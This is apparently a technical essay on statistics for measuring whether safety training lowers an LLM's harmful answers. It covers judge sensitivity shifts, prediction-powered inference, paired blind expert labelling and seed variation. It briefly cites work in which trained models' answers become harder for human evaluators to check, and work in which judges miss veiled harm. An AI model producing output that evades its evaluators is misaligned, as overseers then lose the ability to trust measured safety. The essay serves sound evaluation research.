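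The size of the error depends on how much the missed harm changes:

> drop in caught harm = real drop + rise in missed harm

Missed harm rose from 3% to 8% of answers, so the drop in caught harm overstates the real drop by 5 points. Labelling only flagged answers gives the right drop only when the judge misses the same share of all answers at both checkpoints. Fixed sensitivity doesn't ensure this, because missed harm then falls in proportion to total harm. With a sensitivity of 0.90 at both checkpoints, missed harm would fall from 3% to 2%, and the method would give a drop of 9 points instead of the real 10.

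When experts check the flagged answers, the harmful ones they confirm set a lower limit on harm at each checkpoint. But two lower limits don't put a limit on the difference in harm between checkpoints. To show that training worked, the developer also needs to know how much harm remains among the answers the judge cleared.

### What a check of 100 answers can detect

Beyer and colleagues present their 100-answer check as a manageable way to protect against judges with an unexpectedly high false positive rate on some models. It is well suited to that purpose. If 80 of the 100 sampled answers were harmless, the judge's false positive rate on the circuit-breaker model would produce about 34 wrong flags, compared with about five at its rate on the baseline, a difference too large to mistake for chance.

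Missed harm is harder to measure. A random 100 answers from the new checkpoint in the running example would contain about 20 harmful ones, of which the judge would have caught 12. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that Beyer and colleagues use for success rates, then puts the judge's sensitivity between 0.36 and 0.81. With these limits and the correct false positive rate of 5%, the measured-rate formula gives a true rate for the new checkpoint of 14% to 35%, so the training could have more than halved the rate of harmful answers or increased it.

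The developer can learn more from the same 100 labels by using them to estimate harm directly. About 16 of the sampled answers would be flagged and 84 cleared, and the weighted formula gives a true rate of 20%, with an interval of about 14% to 26%. If the developer also labelled 100 answers from the old checkpoint, the interval for the drop would be roughly 2.5 to 17.5 points. This would suggest that the training helped, but the size of the improvement would remain uncertain.

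Researchers often spread such a check over several models. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that answer questions using retrieved documents, and uses Claude Opus 4.7 to judge 6,920 answers. Two people each labelled 100 of these answers, drawn from five models, and agreed with the judge on 96% and 95% of them. That is strong evidence that the judge is accurate overall. But an even split would give only 20 answers per model. If all five of one annotator's disagreements with the judge concerned the same model, the judge would be wrong on a quarter of that model's sampled answers, even though overall agreement would still be 95%.

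Beyer and colleagues also advise screening answers by hand for false positives wherever possible, particularly when an attack tries many prompts per request. This is sensible for such attacks because false positives accumulate across attempts, but checking only flagged answers can't reveal harmful answers the judge missed. A developer who can get only 100 expert labels should label answers drawn at random from both checkpoints and describe the result as a test for a broken judge.

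### Prediction-powered inference

The weighted formula belongs to a broader family of methods called prediction-powered inference (PPI), which combines a few human labels with many automatic ones. PPI starts from the judge's measured rate and corrects it by the judge's average error on the labelled answers:

> PPI estimate = measured rate on all answers + (expert rate − measured rate, both on the labelled answers)

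Suppose experts label a random 200 of the new checkpoint's answers and find 42 harmful, or 21%. The judge had flagged 36 of the same 200, or 18%, but only 16% of all 1,000. PPI gives 16% + (21% − 18%) = 19%. This estimate is lower than the experts' 21% because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged answers than the full set, and so probably a larger share of harmful ones.

PPI applies the whole 2-point adjustment for the unrepresentative sample, which is too much if the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023) adds a tuning weight, λ, that controls how much the verdicts count:

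> PPI++ estimate = expert rate on the labelled answers + λ × (measured rate on all answers − measured rate on the labelled answers)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the expert labels. The estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen independently of the labels, so the choice affects only precision. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best weight is the share of flagged answers that are harmful minus the share of cleared answers that are harmful. In the running example, it is 0.84 for the old checkpoint and 0.65 for the new one. With a weight of 0.65, the estimate in the example above is about 19.7%.

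Ordinary PPI is less precise than using the expert labels alone when the best weight is below 0.5. This can easily happen after successful safety training, because most flags are false positives when harm is rare. Suppose the true rate is 2%, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5%. Only 27% of flagged answers are harmful, and the best weight is about 0.27. PPI's standard error is then almost 60% larger than that of the expert labels alone, while that of PPI++ is about 12% smaller.

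Chen and colleagues compared these methods with the Rogan-Gladen correction, assuming that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test. They proved that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight does at least as well as PPI, and when verdicts and labels are both yes or no, no standard method can do better than PPI++ with the same data.

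They also derived an estimator that reaches this limit. It replaces each verdict with the share that experts found harmful among answers with that verdict, averages the results, and adds the average remaining error on the labelled answers. With only two possible verdicts, the remaining errors cancel exactly, leaving the weighted formula from the start of this section. So a developer who samples by verdict and weights the results back is already using a yes-or-no judge as efficiently as possible, apart from how they divide labels between groups.

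The differences are large enough to matter in the running example. The table assumes 200 random labels from each checkpoint and uses large-sample formulas.

| Method | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 3.85 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, with each checkpoint's own labels | 3.84 points |
| PPI | 2.71 points |
| PPI++ with the best weights | 2.55 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction gains almost nothing from the judge here, mostly because it divides by the new checkpoint's J of 0.55. Chen and colleagues found bigger gaps between methods when judges were weaker. In their simulations with 2,000 answers, of which experts labelled 20, 100 or 200, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

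Chen and colleagues also used real human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random 10% of the votes as labelled and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90% intervals for the share of votes that Claude Opus 4 won averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. The judges were weak, with estimated J values between 0.14 and 0.46, and there were only 41 to 49 labels. By the standard formula, an interval from those labels alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide. The experiment is good evidence for choosing PPI++ over the other two corrections, but it doesn't show that a weak judge is worth using with so few labels.

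None of these methods fixes the problem of shared calibration. PPI++ needs labels from each model being compared, as Fiedler points out. Chen and colleagues leave for future work the differences in response style between the labelled and tested answers.

Some judges give a score or a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, which allows answers to be divided into finer groups. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divided answers into ten groups by the judge's score and chose a separate PPI++ weight for each group. On 2,727 machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings used this way gave about as narrow an interval as 600 human ratings alone.

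Much of that gain may come from the grouping, not from the correction within each group. In experiments with preference data, Liu and colleagues found that the squared error was 7% to 62% higher without score groups. With proportional sampling from ten groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only 1% to 5%. Estimating a separate correction for each group from the labels made the preference results slightly worse than no correction. Using too many groups can also make the estimate worse. With 100 labels and 40 groups, 30 of the groups got only two labels each, and half as many groups worked better. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with proportional sampling from score groups and a weighted average of the human labels. This suits a before-and-after test, where a simple method also makes the result easier for outsiders to check.

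### Reporting the real change and the judge's change together

The expert labels used to estimate harm also give the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the weighted share of answers that are harmful and flagged, divided by the weighted share that are harmful, whether flagged or cleared. It is 27 ÷ (27 + 3) = 0.90 for the old checkpoint and 12 ÷ (12 + 8) = 0.60 for the new one. The false positive rate is calculated the same way from the harmless answers. With the true rate, sensitivity and false positive rate of each checkpoint, a developer can calculate the three-part split of the measured drop.

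With 100 labels per group, and samples that happen to match their groups exactly, the report for the running example would look like this:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measured drop | 14.5 points | none, since the judge marked every answer |
| Real drop | 10.0 points | 4.5 to 15.5 |
| Fall in sensitivity | 30 points | 14 to 46 |
| Change in false positive rate | 0 points | −2.4 to 2.4 |
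| Part of the measured drop from real change | 7.0 points | 2.7 to 11.3 |
| Part of the measured drop from the judge | 7.5 points | 3.2 to 11.8 |

The table shows that the training worked and that the judge lost sensitivity, but the estimates of the real drop and the judge's share are imprecise. The last two rows always add up to the measured drop, so if one is too high, the other is too low by the same amount.

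*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a paper on AI agents that store records of earlier tasks, gives enough detail to do this for real answers. A person labelled 855 pairs of answers, each with one answer from an agent without memory and one from the same agent with memory. The paper reports the errors of the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, separately for the answers with and without memory.

| | Without memory | With memory |
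|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the person | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| False positive rate | 4.5% | 16.5% |

The measured rate rose by 20.2 points, but the real rate rose by only 11.0. In the three-part split, about 9.5 points of the measured rise come from real change, 0.6 from the judge's slightly higher sensitivity, and 10.2 from its false positives. The paper reports the judge's precision, which barely reflects the increase in false positives. Precision fell only from 0.69 to 0.61 because real harm rose at the same time as the false positive rate. A judge's false positive rate can almost quadruple between two versions of the same system, but this comparison is between two set-ups of one agent, with a single annotator, so it doesn't show what safety training does to a judge.

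Other researchers collect suitable labels but pool them. *SARSteer* (2025) tests a defence for models that take audio input. Annotators labelled 500 answers, some from models with the defence and some without, and didn't know which was which or what the judge had decided. In the published table, which combines both groups, the judge flagged 183 of 186 unsafe answers and 43 of 314 safe ones, a false positive rate of 14%. *SARSteer* argues that the judge therefore overstates the risk and that the defence's real improvement is, if anything, larger than the measured improvement.

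That conclusion is right if the judge's error rates were the same with and without the defence, because constant error rates make the measured change smaller than the real one. But if the judge wrongly flagged 20% of safe answers without the defence and 8% with it, the measured rate could fall by up to 12 points with no real improvement. The false positive rate shifted by that much in the memory experiment. Splitting the existing 500 labels by condition would show whether it happened here too.

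## Matched prompts and blind experts

A developer can also have experts label answers in pairs. Both checkpoints have already answered the same 1,000 prompts, so the developer draws some of those prompts at random, and experts label both answers to each one. Every pair then shows whether harm appeared, disappeared or stayed the same on that prompt, and whether the judge registered the change. This applies prediction-powered inference to the change in harm instead of to each checkpoint's rate:

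> estimated change in harm = average change in verdict over all prompts
> + average over labelled pairs of (change in expert label − change in verdict)

A label or verdict counts as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use an estimator of this form to compare machine translation systems. They prove that the estimator is right on average even if the automatic scores are badly biased.

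Suppose experts label 200 pairs from the running example, and the pairs happen to match the full set exactly.

| In 200 labelled pairs | Old answers | New answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts mark harmful | 60 | 40 | −20 (−10.0 points) |
| Judge flags | 61 | 32 | −29 (−14.5 points) |

The correction is the experts' change minus the judge's change, which is +4.5 points. Over all 1,000 prompts, the judge's verdicts changed by −14.5 points, so the estimated change in harm is −14.5 + 4.5 = −10 points.

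Using the verdicts also adjusts for an unrepresentative sample, as it does when estimating a single checkpoint's rate. If experts had found a drop of only 8 points in the 200 pairs, and flags in those pairs had fallen by 12.5 points, the estimate would still be a 10-point drop.

The developer should fix the number of pairs and draw the prompts before seeing any labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that prediction-powered methods mostly assume that the choice of items to label doesn't depend on earlier results. Adding pairs until the result looks convincing breaks that assumption. So does labelling only the pairs whose verdicts changed, which also leaves out the prompts where the judge cleared both answers and may have missed harm in either. A developer can still pair answers and sample flagged and cleared ones separately by sorting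 prompts into four groups according to their two verdicts and weighting the results.

### How precise the paired estimate is

Only pairs where the label and the verdict disagree about the change add to the correction. If the judge is never wrong about both answers to the same prompt, there are 37 such pairs.

| Judge's mistake | Pairs | Effect on the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Misses harm in the new answer | 16 | +1 each |
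| Wrongly flags the old answer | 7 | +1 each |
| Wrongly flags the new answer | 8 | −1 each |
| Misses harm in the old answer | 6 | −1 each |

The mistake makes the training look better than it is in 23 pairs and worse in 14. The difference is nine pairs out of 200, which gives the 4.5-point correction. The standard deviation across all 200 pairs is 0.43, so the standard error is about 3 points (0.43 divided by the square root of 200). The standard error is 2.7 points for claims about these 1,000 prompts only, because experts have read the answers to a fifth of them.

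The 95% interval for the real drop is therefore about 4 to 16 points, which is good evidence that the training reduced harm. But the interval also contains the measured drop of 14.5 points, so 200 pairs are not enough to show that the judge overstated the improvement.

If the judge makes the same mistake on both answers to a prompt, such as missing veiled instructions before and after training, the label and the verdict both show no change, and the pair adds nothing to the correction. Suppose all 13 of the judge's mistakes on old answers recur on the new answers to the same prompts. The label and the verdict then differ about the change in only 11 pairs. The correction is still 4.5 points, but its standard error falls to 1.6.

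Safety training weakens this cancellation because it changes the answers. Some answers may stay word for word the same, though, and experts don't need to grade those. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that identical answers from a model and its updated version contribute zero to the measured difference under every judge. If both checkpoints gave the same refusal to 250 of the 1,000 prompts, the developer could draw all 200 pairs from the other 750 and multiply the average correction by 0.75. The standard error would fall from 3.0 to about 2.6 points.

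To calculate the interval by resampling, the developer should draw whole prompts, keeping each prompt's two answers together with their labels and verdicts, as Fiedler recommends for any comparison of models. Resampling the two checkpoints separately would lose the cancellation. With few pairs, the usual normal approximation may be poor. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test for that case, though it assumes that the changes are symmetric around their average.

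### How much the judge still adds

Pairing makes the expert labels more informative by themselves, because some prompts get harmful answers from almost any checkpoint and others from none. The judge therefore adds less. The table gives the standard error of the drop in the running example, with 200 labelled pairs and a judge whose mistakes on the two answers are unrelated.

| | Expert labels alone | Judge at full weight | Judge at the best weight |
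|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before and after is unrelated | 3.8 points | 2.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Every prompt that still draws harm drew it before | 1.9 points | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |

Real checkpoints probably fall between the two rows. In the bottom row, the formula at the start of this section is less precise than an estimate that ignores the judge. The tuning weight from PPI++ fixes this by multiplying the verdict changes in both terms. The best weight, which is the covariance between label changes and verdict changes divided by the variance of the verdict changes, is 0.33 in the bottom row and 0.77 in the top row.

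Gao and colleagues also derive the share of expert labels that using the judge saves. When there are many unlabelled prompts, this share is about the square of the correlation between changes in the labels and changes in the judge's verdicts. It is 55% in the top row and 26% in the bottom row.

For a judge with the same error rates on both versions, Li derives how the saving shrinks. Under some simplifying assumptions, the extra labels that the judge is worth in a comparison equal its worth for a single rate multiplied by

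> (1 − correlation of the two versions' outcomes) ÷ (1 − correlation of the judge's errors on them)

Suppose 100 labels plus the judge are worth 160 labels without it when estimating one checkpoint's harm rate. Now suppose the same judge is used to compare two checkpoints on matched prompts, and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.75. If the judge's errors are uncorrelated between the two checkpoints, 100 labelled pairs plus the judge are worth only 115 pairs without it. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 130.

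Measured savings in human labels vary widely. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of single image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence in place of a judge. This improved the estimates about as much as collecting 50% more human labels would have. In Li's comparisons of coding agents, adding the judge to 80 labelled pairs narrowed the interval by only 5%, a saving of about 10% of the labels. Reusing the old version's error rates raised the average comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li therefore favours paired labelling of current outputs, although the saving from the judge is small.

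### Labelling both checkpoints under the same conditions

The correction treats expert labels as the truth, so anything that makes experts stricter or more lenient with one checkpoint biases the measured effect of training. Suppose one team labels the old answers and another labels the new ones, and the second team misses one in ten harmful answers that the first would have caught. The new harm rate is then measured as 18% instead of 20%, and the drop as 12 points instead of 10.

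The same experts should therefore label both checkpoints' answers, with the same rubric and in the same weeks. Reusing any labels of the old answers from an earlier test would halve the cost, but it could create a difference that the training did not cause, because experts' standards change with practice and developers revise rubrics. Mixing the two sets of answers in random order spreads any remaining drift in standards evenly across both checkpoints, as Campbell and Stanley proposed for essay grading.

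The rubric has to state what counts as harm, including in mild cases, because experts who disagree about those cases will add noise. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, give an example in which two models answered a request for insults and an automatic judge marked both answers as fulfilling it. One answer was a mild remark about the economy, which a separate tool scored 0.04 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other was a string of abuse that scored 0.90. If the experts record severity as well as a yes or no, the developer can also see whether the remaining harm has become milder.

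Experts should not see the judge's verdicts. If they defer to the judge on half of the answers where they would have disagreed with it, the correction in the running example shrinks from 4.5 points to about 2.3, and the estimated drop rises to about 12.3 points. If they always deferred, the estimate would equal the measured drop.

In a paired design, having one expert read both answers to a prompt cancels that expert's personal strictness, but each answer can affect how the expert judges the other. A blatantly harmful old answer can make a veiled new one look harmless, and reading them together makes it easier to guess which is the old one. Wen and colleagues let each evaluator see a question only once, partly because seeing it again might improve the evaluator's judgement.

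Four experts can follow that rule and still label every answer twice. For half of the prompts, chosen at random, experts A and B read the old answer while C and D read the new one, and for the other half they swap. With 200 prompts, each expert reads 100 old and 100 new answers and never sees the same prompt twice.

With only 400 readings available, double labelling would cut the sample from 200 pairs to 100 and raise the standard error from about 3 points to over 4. A compromise is to label only a random quarter of the pairs twice and report how often the experts disagree at each checkpoint. If they disagree much more often about the new answers, those answers are probably harder to label.

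### When the wording reveals the checkpoint

Experts who expect the training to have worked may give the new answers the benefit of the doubt, and hiding the checkpoint's name guards against this. AI graders can be influenced by this kind of information. In *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o picked its own answers as winners more often when told which were its own, and the win rate shifted by 13 points. That experiment did not test human experts, but hiding the name is easy.

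Safety training often leaves a recognisable style, which can undermine blinding. If half of the new answers open with the same refusal sentence and almost none of the old ones do, experts will work out the pattern within an hour. Academic reviewing has a similar weakness. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), a language model saw each paper's title and abstract and picked the right author from five candidates 42% of the time. People managed 11%, which is worse than random guessing, so they don't always notice identifying clues, but a stock refusal is a much more obvious clue than a research topic.

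Developers can reduce the problem in several ways, none of which is complete:

- They can delete the stock opening and closing sentences before experts read the answers, as in the style-swap test, and make similar cuts to old answers so that a missing opening isn't itself a clue. Deletion is unsafe where the sentence affects the meaning, for example where it says that the instructions below are fictional.
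- They can mix in answers from other models that refuse in the same style, and tell experts only that the answers come from several systems.
- They can ask experts to point to the specific passage that makes an answer harmful. An expert who has to find usable detail has less room to rely on a general impression.

Rewriting every answer in a neutral style would hide more, but, as in the style-swap test, the rewriter might change the content.

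The developer can also test the blinding by asking experts, after they finish labelling, to guess which checkpoint wrote each answer. With 400 answers, half from each checkpoint, correct guesses on more than about 55% would be hard to explain by chance. In that case the report shouldn't describe the labelling as blind, although recognising the checkpoint doesn't prove that an expert labelled unfairly. The developer should also check whether the drop is similar among answers whose checkpoint the experts couldn't identify.

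### When the experts' accuracy changes too

Blinding removes the effect of evaluators' expectations, but it can't help if the new answers are harder to assess. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators who didn't know which checkpoint wrote an answer still became worse at catching errors after the model was trained.

Suppose the experts recognise 98% of the old checkpoint's harmful answers but only 85% of the new one's, and never mark a harmless answer harmful. They would find harm rates of 29.4% and 17.0%, a drop of 12.4 points. As they labelled more pairs, the paired estimate would approach 12.4 points instead of the true 10, the same kind of error as the AI judge's but smaller.

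Relabelling a fixed set of old answers can reveal a drift in experts' standards, but not a loss of accuracy on new answers. Li makes this point about AI judges, which some developers monitor by re-scoring a frozen set of labelled outputs. This can reveal that the judge has changed, but not that the new version's answers are harder for it to judge, because the frozen set doesn't contain them.

The simplest remedy is to give evaluators more time. Evaluators in the experiments by Wen and colleagues worked under tight time limits, while the correct choices in question answering came from three to five people working without a limit. A developer could have senior experts re-read a random subset of pairs at their own pace and treat the faster labels as the "judge" in the paired formula. The subset would have to be large, because in the example above, re-reading 50 pairs slowly would change only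 about two labels, and the correction would be 2.4 points with a standard error of 2.7. A check of that size can detect a severe loss of accuracy but can't measure a moderate one. If time is limited, it may be better to read fewer pairs slowly from the start.

Developers can label some harms by checking the outcome instead of relying on an expert's impression. For example, they can run suspected malicious code on an isolated machine. Similarly, Wen and colleagues ran programs against an average of 34 tests each, and Li used software test results to decide whether a coding agent had succeeded. Li treats those results as a reference standard, not the truth, because the tests also contain mistakes. The rubric must also specify whether code that doesn't work counts as harmless, which Fraser and colleagues leave open. Labels for hate speech and weapon instructions still depend on expert judgement,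 because hate speech has no outcome to check and nobody can safely test the instructions.

Second opinions help most on answers that experts disagree about. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* gives a good example of the procedure. Two annotators labelled every answer separately, without knowing which model wrote it or how the judge had labelled it. They then settled all 332 disagreements together before anyone compared their labels with the judge's, so that the judge could not influence the reference labels.

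The paper then tested whether its judge had created a difference between two kinds of model pair in a measure of how similarly the paired models respond. On the same prompts, one comparison gave a difference of 0.246 with human labels and 0.263 with the judge's. The gap was 0.017 (95% interval −0.136 to 0.176). There was no sign that the judge had created the difference, but the interval includes errors more than half as large as the difference.

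Re-reading only the answers where the experts and the judge disagree would reduce the review in the running example from 400 answers to 37, but it carries two risks. If the experts reconsider only answers that they marked harmless and the judge flagged, the review can only raise the number of answers labeled harmful, and it may raise it more at one checkpoint than at the other. The review also misses veiled harm that neither the experts nor the judge caught, which is the kind most likely to distort the result. The developer should include disagreements in both directions, add a random selection of undisputed answers, and not tell the reviewers why any answer was included.

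### One training run is one draw

Even perfect labels on all 1,000 pairs would describe only one new checkpoint. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples, so a second run with the same data and settings would produce a different model. This variation matters little if the developer only wants to know whether the checkpoint it plans to release is safer, but it matters a great deal if the developer claims that the training method reduces harm by 10 points.

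Fraser and colleagues measured this kind of variation in 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on ordinary question-and-answer data with no safety-related questions. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave each checkpoint the 440 SORRY-Bench requests and scored the answers with the benchmark's own judge.

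In the most extreme case, a Llama model's harm score after four passes ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. That 9-point gap is almost as large as the real drop in the running example. Chance in 440 answers would typically spread five scores over less than 5 points, so differences between the trained models probably explain part of the gap. No person labelled the answers, so changes in the judge's accuracy between runs could also explain some of it.

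The group also tested individual models five times each. Scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, so a stable score before training doesn't guarantee a stable one afterwards. Llama models were on average more harmful when they sampled words more randomly, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run might have concluded the opposite.

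These effects may differ in size for safety training. The models were small, and ordinary fine-tuning substantially increased their harm scores in every set-up, whereas safety training is meant to lower them. The experiments show that a single run can mislead, but measuring the variation for a particular safety method requires repeating that method.

The training can be repeated without more expert labels. Suppose the real drop varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, and 200 labelled pairs give a measurement error of 3 points.

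| Design | Standard error for the method's average drop |
|---|---|
| One run, 200 labelled pairs | √(4² + 3²) = 5.0 points |
| Five runs, 40 labelled pairs each | √(4² ÷ 5 + 3²) = 3.5 points |

Each of the five runs should have its own random prompts for labelling, because the judge's mistakes may differ between runs. The judge should mark every answer from every run. The developer has to estimate the run-to-run variation from only five results, so a 95% interval should extend about 2.8 standard errors each way instead of the usual 2.

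Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that training a large model five times may be too expensive, but argue that anyone who claims one method is more effective than another needs some estimate of how much results vary between training runs. They ask reviewers to consider that five runs of one model may be worth more than single runs of five models.
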